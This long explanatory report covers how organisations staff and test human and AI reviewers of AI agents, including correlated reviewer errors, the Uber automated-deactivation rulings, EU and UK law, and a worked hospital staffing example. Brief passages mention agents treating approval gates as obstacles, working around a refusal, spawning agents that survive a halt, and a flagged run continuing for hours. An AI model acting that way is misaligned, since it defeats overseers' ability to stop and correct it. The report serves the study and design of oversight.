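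The bias was strongest when a model had just produced the action itself, and weak or absent with examples from elsewhere. An organisation that tests an AI reviewer only on examples from elsewhere may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work. The test should include mistakes that the agent really made.

### Whether a different model helps

The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model makes reviewers' errors more independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one of Anthropic's models. Two reviews by that model in new conversations found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

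The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because software compared the reviews with Korean error descriptions and many of the original model's reviews were in English.

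Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

This is the covariance formula from the Citibank case in another form. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad cases, with a correlation of 0.36. Both will miss the same 9.8% of bad cases. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one reviewer and the correlation falls to 0.26, that share drops to 8.2%. If the correlation instead stays at 0.36 but one reviewer's miss rate falls to 10%, the share drops to 6.3%.

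Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models that judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Judging fixed statements is simpler than reviewing an agent's actions, but an organisation that picks a weaker reviewer just because it comes from another company could easily end up worse off.

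Adding more models has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to about k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ] independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

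This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

### When an AI reviewer is independent enough

An AI model can serve as an independent reviewer if it works in a separate conversation and has no stake in finishing the task. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that OpenAI separates the roles of agent and reviewer because an agent under pressure to complete a task may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer also needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as the original invoice instead of the agent's summary.

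The people whose work is under review should not control the reviewer's instructions. A department that can rewrite an AI reviewer's rules or switch it off has the same power over it as a manager who sets a human reviewer's pay. Claude Code lets users adjust many of the classifier's rules, which may be reasonable for a programmer working alone but would be a poor arrangement for a department spending an organisation's money. Firm limits should also be in the software settings rather than in the conversation. Anthropic warns that if the software later shortens the conversation, the classifier can lose track of a limit that the user only typed there.

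Even with this separation, an organisation should test an AI reviewer on past mistakes and deliberately planted errors, as it would a human reviewer. If the reviewer catches most of the agent's mistakes without blocking much legitimate work, it can take over routine approvals, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. Giving the reviewer a different name and job title will not fix it if it approves the agent's mistakes.

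An AI is a poor final reviewer when the decision depends on information missing from the records or on whose needs should come first. For the hospital group, an AI could check whether a supplier's quotations are missing, add up past spending and block a payment that exceeds the limit. It could not know that the radiology manager expects a second scanner to fail next month unless somebody had written that down. It also could not decide whether orthopaedics or gynaecology should have the operating theatre on Thursday without rules that rank their patients, and somebody at the hospital would have to be accountable for those rules.

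## What the law counts as real human review: Uber, the EU and Singapore

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had closed three drivers' accounts by automated means alone, although Uber said two employees had examined each case. The ruling indicates what an organisation may have to prove if it claims that people, rather than software, made a decision.

### The rule on solely automated decisions

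Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

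The rule applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so if a signature counted as human involvement, any company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". European regulators' guidelines therefore count human involvement only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings.

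Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so many approval gates fall outside it. The hospital group could let its agent buy a sterilising machine from an unlisted company without breaking this rule, though that might be unwise. But Article 22 could well cover an agent's decision about which patient's operation to postpone.

### What Uber said its reviewers did

Four drivers challenged Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied.

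Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the law firm De Clercq. Both reviewers started from the same fraud signal, so their errors were probably not independent and the rule protected drivers less than it appears to.

In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's explanation and found that there had been meaningful human intervention. The appeal court overturned this finding. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

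The two courts heard similar descriptions of the process, but the appeal court wanted evidence that it had affected decisions. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the reviewers worked in Cracow and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

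Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible, so the driver lost on this point.

Contact with the driver matters because fraud software has only the data it receives. It might flag a driver for strange detours, for example, when the driver could have explained that a bridge was closed. A reviewer who reads only the software's report cannot learn this, however much time they have. But an interview is only indirect evidence of real review, since a reviewer can listen and then follow the software's recommendation regardless. Better evidence would include cases in which reviewers overruled ERAF, and records of their training and of what they examined. Internal protocols only describe how reviewers are supposed to work.

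### What a finding of human review costs the driver

The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Uber therefore had to tell the three drivers which factors counted against them and how heavily, but it did not have to tell the driver who had been interviewed.

Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a reviewer can escape the restriction on automated decisions and may also no longer have to explain its software. Drivers would then find it harder to show that the reviewer had accepted a bad recommendation.

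Uber rejected the drivers' requests partly because, it said, the details were trade secrets and fraudsters could use them. The court thought this could not justify withholding everything. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, Uber had only supplied more information about its human review. The €584,000 penalty covered 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day.

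### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for a different failure. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently closed the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022.

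The 2023 case was about whether the employees' review was real, whereas these later findings were that there was no review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that the company's safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal.

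The fine also concerns when review must happen. A review after a suspension can restore the account, but the driver has already lost several days' income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber could reasonably answer that it needs to stop some fraud at once, but it might do so by withholding payment for the suspicious trips and letting the driver keep working until someone has reviewed the case.

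For some decisions, no realistic number of reviewers would be enough. A foundation is suing Uber in the Netherlands over software that sets drivers' pay and offers them trips. It says this software also breaches Article 22 (WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). Suppose Uber arranged 100,000 trips a day in the countries concerned. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts, and passengers would have to wait for each review. If the foundation wins, Uber would probably have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or change how the software sets pay.

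### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is close to the test that Uber failed in Amsterdam.

Failing it has milder consequences. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British driver could therefore lose an account automatically and get a human review only by asking for one. Few people may ask, as Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials.

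### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to a decision once an organisation makes it. The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies design a system and who oversees it, if the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. That list includes AI that employers use to hire people, allocate tasks or end a working relationship.

Article 14 is mainly for the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

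- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Even if the provider supplies a working override button, the deployer can still break the law by assigning oversight to someone who isn't allowed to press it. Some advisers in Poland's employment services were not allowed to override the system they used.

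Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate, though a false match may do the most harm in those settings.

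The two people need not be very independent of each other. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Both may also be looking at the same blurred image. Asking one of them to check something other than the face, such as whether the suspect was in another city at the time, would help more than asking a third person to look at the image.

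The Act might not have covered Uber's fraud software. Under another recital, AI does not include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. BDK Advokati describes ERAF as working from dozens of rules, so a court would have to look at how Uber developed them. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap because it applies to any automated processing.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's duties on automation bias and trained overseers and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It draws on the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. If a bank's trained staff have full authority to depart from the score but hardly ever do, the score is effectively the decision.

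### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report (2026)). The change is in a new version of the Act's Article 113. It covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

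The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. Until the delay ends, an employee who loses a job because of an AI system's recommendation has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Independence and caseload

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires overseers to be independent of the people whose targets depend on the system. A manager whose pay depends on how many fraud cases the team closes could be the overseer, with the required competence, training and authority. The articles also set no limit on caseload. A regulator could argue that someone with 1,000 cases a day lacks the "necessary support", but the deployer could reply that it had supplied training, software and a helpline. California's rule for clinicians who deny care also doesn't require this independence or limit caseload.

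The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, asks in its guidance for reviewers who are independent and have manageable caseloads. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated under the law. The guidance is advice on how to comply, so an organisation does not break the law just by departing from it. The ICO put its AI guidance under review after the 2025 Act passed, because it explains a version of Article 22 that no longer applies in Britain.

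The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 should give platform workers firmer protection. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and must protect those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing the job, including when they override the software. This directly addresses an overseer's fear of losing their job, though the overseer can still report to a manager with targets. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

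Singapore's government offers advice written specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as irreversible or high-stakes actions, and regular audits of whether oversight still works.

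The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can step in at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it acts alone and people may check afterwards. The hospital group's agent would be at the third level for most purchases. The framework is useful because Article 14 requires the system to allow human intervention but does not specify which of an agent's hundreds of steps should wait for a person's approval.

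In May, IMDA added advice to monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Response times can be revealing, as Cigna's records show, but override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers and 50 of them are innocent. A careful reviewer who clears 40 of the innocent drivers and nobody else will have an override rate of 4%. A reviewer who clears 40 drivers at random will have the same rate, but only about two of those drivers will be innocent. A rate close to zero is also ambiguous, since it may come from excellent software or from a reviewer who approves everything. An auditor would need to examine some of the cases to tell these situations apart.

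The table compares the rules. All of them apply to more organisations than the American bank supervisors' guidance on models, which excludes AI agents.

| Source | Does it bind? | What it requires or advises for reviewers | Independence and caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Real involvement, which regulators interpret as authority and competence to change the decision | No specific rule |
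| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Meaningful involvement, or human intervention on request | No specific rule |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Competence, training, authority and support | No specific rule |
| Platform Work Directive | Through national law | A person decides on suspensions and closures | Protection from dismissal; enough staff |
| ICO guidance | No | Reviewers who genuinely assess the output | Both |
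| IMDA framework | No | Approval at significant checkpoints, with regular audits | Monitoring of override rates and response times |

### Whether requiring human review makes things worse

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many such requirements do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of those who chose the algorithm.

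Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public could then examine and contest that justification. An agency that found its staff could not spot the algorithm's mistakes would have to fix the algorithm or do without it, rather than simply add a reviewer.

Someone can accept most of Green's evidence and still defend the present rules. A legal duty to provide real review gives the people affected a right they can enforce. Without Article 22, Uber would not have needed to claim that its employees decided, and the drivers would have had no finding to appeal. Human review can also uncover facts that no test of the algorithm would, such as the driver's account of what happened. Green's objection is strongest where nobody checks whether the oversight is real.

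Each argument fits part of the Uber case. In 2021, a court accepted a description of two diligent employees as enough, which is the kind of reassurance Green warns about. Uber then kept describing its human review when it was supposed to explain the software. The appeal court insisted on evidence, which supports the defence, because Uber lost the legal benefit of a review it could not show was real.

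But enforcement was slow and depended on determined drivers backed by a union. The 2026 fine concerns conduct that began eight years earlier, and Uber's appeal is still pending. Because the 2023 case was largely about the drivers' right to information, the court did not need to find out how often ERAF accused innocent people. Uber could have met the court's concern about contact by interviewing every driver for five minutes, even if the interviews cleared no more innocent drivers than before.

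For this reason Green's demand for evidence in advance seems right, even though his study was about governments. Uber could have taken a few hundred past fraud flags, investigated them thoroughly to find out which were wrong, and tested whether its Cracow team identified the wrong ones from the information it normally saw. If the team had missed most of them, Uber would have known before closing anyone's account that it needed better software, or reviewers who phoned the driver. Article 22 would still be necessary, because a company that profits from quick decisions has little reason to run such a test unless someone can later ask for the results.

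## Checking for reviewers before work is delegated: a worked example

The European, British and Californian laws on human review set no maximum caseload, so an organisation that hands work to an agent has to find out for itself whether it has enough reviewers. It can do so before the agent starts, in eight steps:

1. List the approval gates.
2. Name the eligible reviewers and deputies for each gate.
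3. Strike out anyone with a stake in the decisions.
4. Measure how long a proper review takes.
5. Calculate the daily load and compare it with the hours available.
6. Test how many bad cases the reviewers catch.
7. Rehearse a refusal and a halt.
8. Decide how much work to delegate, if any.

Suppose the hospital group wants to extend its agent to all its sites, where it would handle 4,000 orders, invoices and bookings a day. The group's figures are invented, but a real organisation would do the same arithmetic.

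### Who can review

The group's approval table already lists the gates. To learn how often each one would stop the agent, the group runs a one-month trial in which the agent only prepares actions and staff carry them out. Exceptions make up 3% of items, reserve requests 0.5% and operations conflicts 1%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises organisations to convert such rates into the number of cases people can expect to handle. At 4,000 items a day, the group can expect 120 exceptions, 20 reserve requests and 40 conflicts daily.

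The group then finds 11 people with the authority to approve exceptions. Four run departments that make most of the requests, one configures the agent, and one is married to a supplier's sales director. Excluding these six leaves five. The department heads could review requests from departments other than their own, but two heads who regularly approve each other's purchases both have a reason to be lenient.

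The group should also compare the lists for different gates. If the deputy chief finance officer is on the lists for both exceptions and reserves, her hours count only once.

### Review time and load

Review times should come from reviewers who open the evidence and whose decisions turn out to be sound. Timing people who approve at a glance would produce a low figure, and the group would conclude that it needs very few reviewers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research in which promotions that cut patent examiners' hours per application led them to search less, approve more applications and grant weaker patents.

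In the trial, a proper review takes 12 minutes for an exception, 25 for a reserve request and 15 for a conflict. Each reviewer has four usable hours a day, because the rest goes to their ordinary job, and is absent 20% of the time. The number of reviewers needed is

reviewers = cases × minutes ÷ [60 × usable hours × (1 − absence)]

| | Exceptions | Reserve requests | Operations conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
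| Cases a day | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| Minutes for each | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Hours of review a day | 24 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Reviewers present | 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers on the list | 7.5, so 8 | 2.6, so 3 | 3.1, so 4 |

The group has only five independent reviewers for exceptions. On an average day four are present, and their 16 hours are enough for 80 exceptions. Since 3% of items are exceptions, the agent can handle at most about 2,667 items a day (80 ÷ 0.03).

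If the group let the agent run at 4,000 items anyway, each exception would get eight minutes instead of 12. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes a mere formality.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Even 2,667 items a day would be too many, because reviewers could handle that number only if they were busy for every usable minute. Cases arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save the time they spend waiting in quiet hours for use in busy ones.

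Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, it gives

average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × s

Here ρ is the load (the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up), s is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the simplest model c is 1, so the middle term is also 1. At 80% load, a case then waits an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 review times before anyone opens it. At 95% load it waits 19. If reviews average 12 minutes, those waits are 48 minutes and nearly four hours. At 100% load there is no stable average, and the queue tends to keep growing.

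Cases wait less when reviewers share one queue. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses the Erlang C formula, which covers several reviewers who take the next case as they become free. With four exception reviewers, the average wait is about 9 minutes at 80% load and 53 minutes at 95%. To keep the queue shared, the group should avoid assigning each site's exceptions to a particular reviewer, unless only that person understands them.

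Absences will also leave a list of eight reviewers short on some days. Reviewing 120 exceptions takes six people. If each of the eight is absent independently on 20% of days, an average of 6.4 will be present, but five or fewer will be present on about 20% of days. With ten on the list, this happens on about 3% of days.

Reviewers will also need time to check a sample of the items that the agent settles alone. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) counts these audits and ordinary reviews against the same limit, and tests this by simulating audits on historical fraud data. If error rates stayed stable, software could decide 84.4% of cases in one data set, but people still had to review 24.1% because they also audited some of the automated ones.

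Long queues can also make reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue does best by checking only the riskier outputs and spending less time on each, because every minute spent on one case delays the others. As a result, outputs get less scrutiny when the agent is busiest.

Planning for about 80% load therefore seems reasonable. The five exception reviewers can then handle 64 exceptions a day, which limits the agent to about 2,130 items. For the full 4,000 items, the group would need ten exception reviewers instead of eight.

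Urgent conflicts need a separate calculation. If three conflict reviewers are present and share a queue, their 10 hours of work fill 83% of their 12 hours. The average case waits about 21 minutes and takes another 15 to review. This delay is fine for next week's timetable, but two surgeons who want the same theatre now need a faster decision, so somebody has to be on duty whenever the theatres are open. Covering one post around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. Someone scheduled for five shifts who misses 20% of them covers four, so the post needs six people, however few conflicts arise at night.

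### Testing the catch rate

The load calculation shows only that reviewers have time to look. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers cannot in practice judge independently, and recommends testing their power directly.

Over a month, the group places 50 seeded errors among the real exceptions, such as an order with a forged quotation or a purchase that someone has split in two. Reviewers refuse 45, a catch rate of 90%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because another 50 errors might have gone differently. If p is the observed rate and n the number of seeded errors, Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of

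[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Catching 45 out of 50 gives a range of about 79% to 96%. Suppose one in ten real exceptions ought to fail. With 64 exceptions a day and 20 working days a month, the reviewers would let through about 6 to 27 bad ones a month. The group has to decide whether it could accept 27. Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the range to 85–93%.

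Fifty errors are far too few to rank individual reviewers. Each of the five sees about ten, and a reviewer who catches all ten could still have a true catch rate of 72%.

The group should also count how many good requests the reviewers refuse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a measure called d′, which separates the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from a general willingness to refuse:

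d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In this formula, z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad cases but refuses 20% of good ones scores 2.12. One who catches 80% of bad cases and refuses 5% of good ones scores 2.49, and so is better at telling bad cases from good ones. This comparison also needs a large test. In Gan and Gan's example, a single score from a test of 100 bad and 100 good cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so a gap of 0.37 between two reviewers could easily be due to chance.

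The test conditions also matter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what careful evaluation finds when there is enough time. If the group's reviewers catch 95% of errors on a quiet day and 70% on a busy one, they need fewer cases, which would probably help more than extra training.

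If reviewers normally see an AI system's warnings, some tests should leave the warnings out. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to find growths (adenomas). Afterward, when the doctors worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. But a reviewer who rarely works unaided may well lose the skill, and without such tests the group would find out only when the software failed.

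Some regulators require regular practice for this reason. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. The hospital group could require each deputy to review a minimum number of exceptions every quarter, some of them without the AI's advice.

### Rehearsing a refusal and a halt

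A reviewer must be able to stop a bad case as well as spot it. The group could test this by planting an urgent request to buy from an unlisted supplier, in the name of a senior surgeon who has agreed to take part. It would then see whether the reviewer refuses, whether anyone presses them to change their mind, and whether the agent tries to buy the same thing another way.

The rehearsal should also test what an approval allows. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), approval permits only the specific action the reviewer saw. The group could approve a £20,000 order, change it to £30,000 and check that the software blocks the changed order.

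To rehearse a halt, a reviewer orders the agent to stop, and someone measures the time until its last action ends. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. An agent that handles 4,000 items in an eight-hour day would handle 1,250 more in that time.

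Reid and colleagues warn that agents can start other agents, which may keep running after the first one stops. A halt drill should therefore include checking the hospital's own systems for new orders and payments, rather than relying on a status light in the agent's software.

### Deciding how much to delegate

The group wanted the agent to handle 4,000 items a day, but it has enough reviewers for about 2,130. It could start at that level and add work as more independent reviewers pass the test. Its staff could also keep handling the types of order that cause most exceptions.

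Another option is to reduce the number of exceptions. If a third of them involve a few good suppliers missing from the approved list, vetting and adding those suppliers would lower the exception rate from 3% to 2%. The same five reviewers could then support 3,200 items a day. But adding a supplier approves many future purchases in advance, so the people who may change the approval table should make that decision. None of them should be under pressure to raise the agent's limit.

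Having enough reviewers is not a reason to go ahead if the lower end of the catch-rate range is unacceptable or the halt drill fails. If the agent builds a good record, the group could loosen review in stages, as Utah does with AI prescriptions.

### When too many cases arrive

The group should write its overload rules before the agent starts, because on a busy day the easiest response is to approve faster. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. When cases exceed it, the organisation must slow the agent, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. To detect overload early, it would track how long cases have been waiting and each reviewer's approvals per hour, time per approval, overrides and catch rate.

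For the hospital group, ordinary software could recalculate the agent's limit each morning. If only three exception reviewers are present, they can handle 48 exceptions at 80% load, so the limit falls from about 2,130 items to 1,600. If the queue still grows, the agent stops routine reorders and continues only with urgent items. The agent should not influence which items count as urgent.

Adding reviewers works only if they have already trained and passed the test. Gan and Gan point out that training begun after a problem starts cannot help with decisions due before the training takes effect. The group could keep a few qualified people in other jobs and call on them when needed.

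*Law at the Speed of AI* offers two responses to a flood of referrals: narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope seems better when reviewers are short of time, since a second approver doubles the work.

A sudden surge in flags may call for halting the agent completely. Pistillo and colleagues note that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week, chosen from roughly 100,000 that monitoring software flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency, but an agent that kept working in the meantime would add to the backlog.

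A request should not count as approved because nobody answered it in time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice to customers who build agents. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds that organisations should monitor queue length to notice when reviews pile up. Besanson also requires denial when nobody answers in time.

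Denial by default is safe only if the deadline gives a reviewer enough time to get to the request and review it. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager. The hospital group's exceptions take 12 minutes to review, so with the same deadline the software would deny every request that received a proper review. Staff would soon look for a way around the approval step.

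Conflicts over operations cannot wait, so if neither the reviewer nor the deputy answers, the system should apply a rule that people approved beforehand, such as giving the theatre to the more urgent patient.

These rules deal with busy days, but not with steady growth. Naito shows that if review work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise unchanged, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Limiting how much work enters review can prevent overload for longer. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and a limit means turning people away or making them wait. A hospital group that controls its own agent can simply set a lower daily limit.

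### Which of the 2026 proposals have been tested

Several of these works propose capacity rules or conditions for effective review. Ghanem, who proposed the coincident-failure ratio, also lists seven conditions for effective human review: competence, enough time, the right information, a judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the machine's, continued vigilance, organisational independence and authority to halt. Each has an indicator, such as the catch rate on seeded errors or the time a halt takes in a drill.

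| Proposal | What it would control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Maximum load per reviewer and the response to overload | No test reported |
| Ghanem | Seven conditions for effective review | No new experiment; hypotheses for others to test |
| Naito | Work entering review and total review time | Simulation with assumed values |
| Gan and Gan | The level of unaided skill that reviewers must keep | Mathematical model, with related evidence from medicine and aviation |
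| Besanson | Deadlines, denial on timeout, and staffing tied to the rule for referrals | Simulated purchasing task that tested the software |
| Deng | Which fraud decisions to automate within a review limit | Historical fraud data with simulated audits |

None of these tests measured whether a capacity limit made real reviewers catch more errors. This matches the assessment in *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for AI applications, that organisations have widely specified oversight methods but independent evaluations have mostly used simulated conditions.

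The simulations are still useful for ruling out bad plans. In Naito's simulation, limiting submissions and scoring each one by how much work it causes postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to game the score within about six years, and a simulation can't show how quickly they would learn.

Seeded errors have been used for longer in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are already known to the people testing the laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' monitoring software flags. The hospital group would therefore learn more about its reviewers from its own trial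 than from any of these proposals.

### Whether the checks cost too much

One objection to seeded errors is the time they take. In the hospital group, reviewing 50 a month takes ten hours, about 3% of the five exception reviewers' 320 hours. Writing them at half an hour each takes someone else another 25 hours. The group can spare this time, but it could not test every gate this heavily. Deng found a similar trade-off in his simulations, where too few audits gave too little evidence to automate decisions and too many added to the workload.

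The damage to trust may be harder to repair. Reviewers who discover that managers have planted fake cases may feel tricked and start looking for fakes instead of judging requests. The group should tell reviewers that tests take place, though not which cases are tests, and share the results soon afterwards. Reviewers who have been warned may be more careful than usual when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high. Punishing individuals over the results would be unfair with only ten cases each, and it would encourage reviewers to refuse good requests to be safe. Software should also remove each planted case before any money moves.

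A stronger objection is that this much review cancels the savings from the agent. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its drafts and fixing missed errors takes less time than doing the work by hand.

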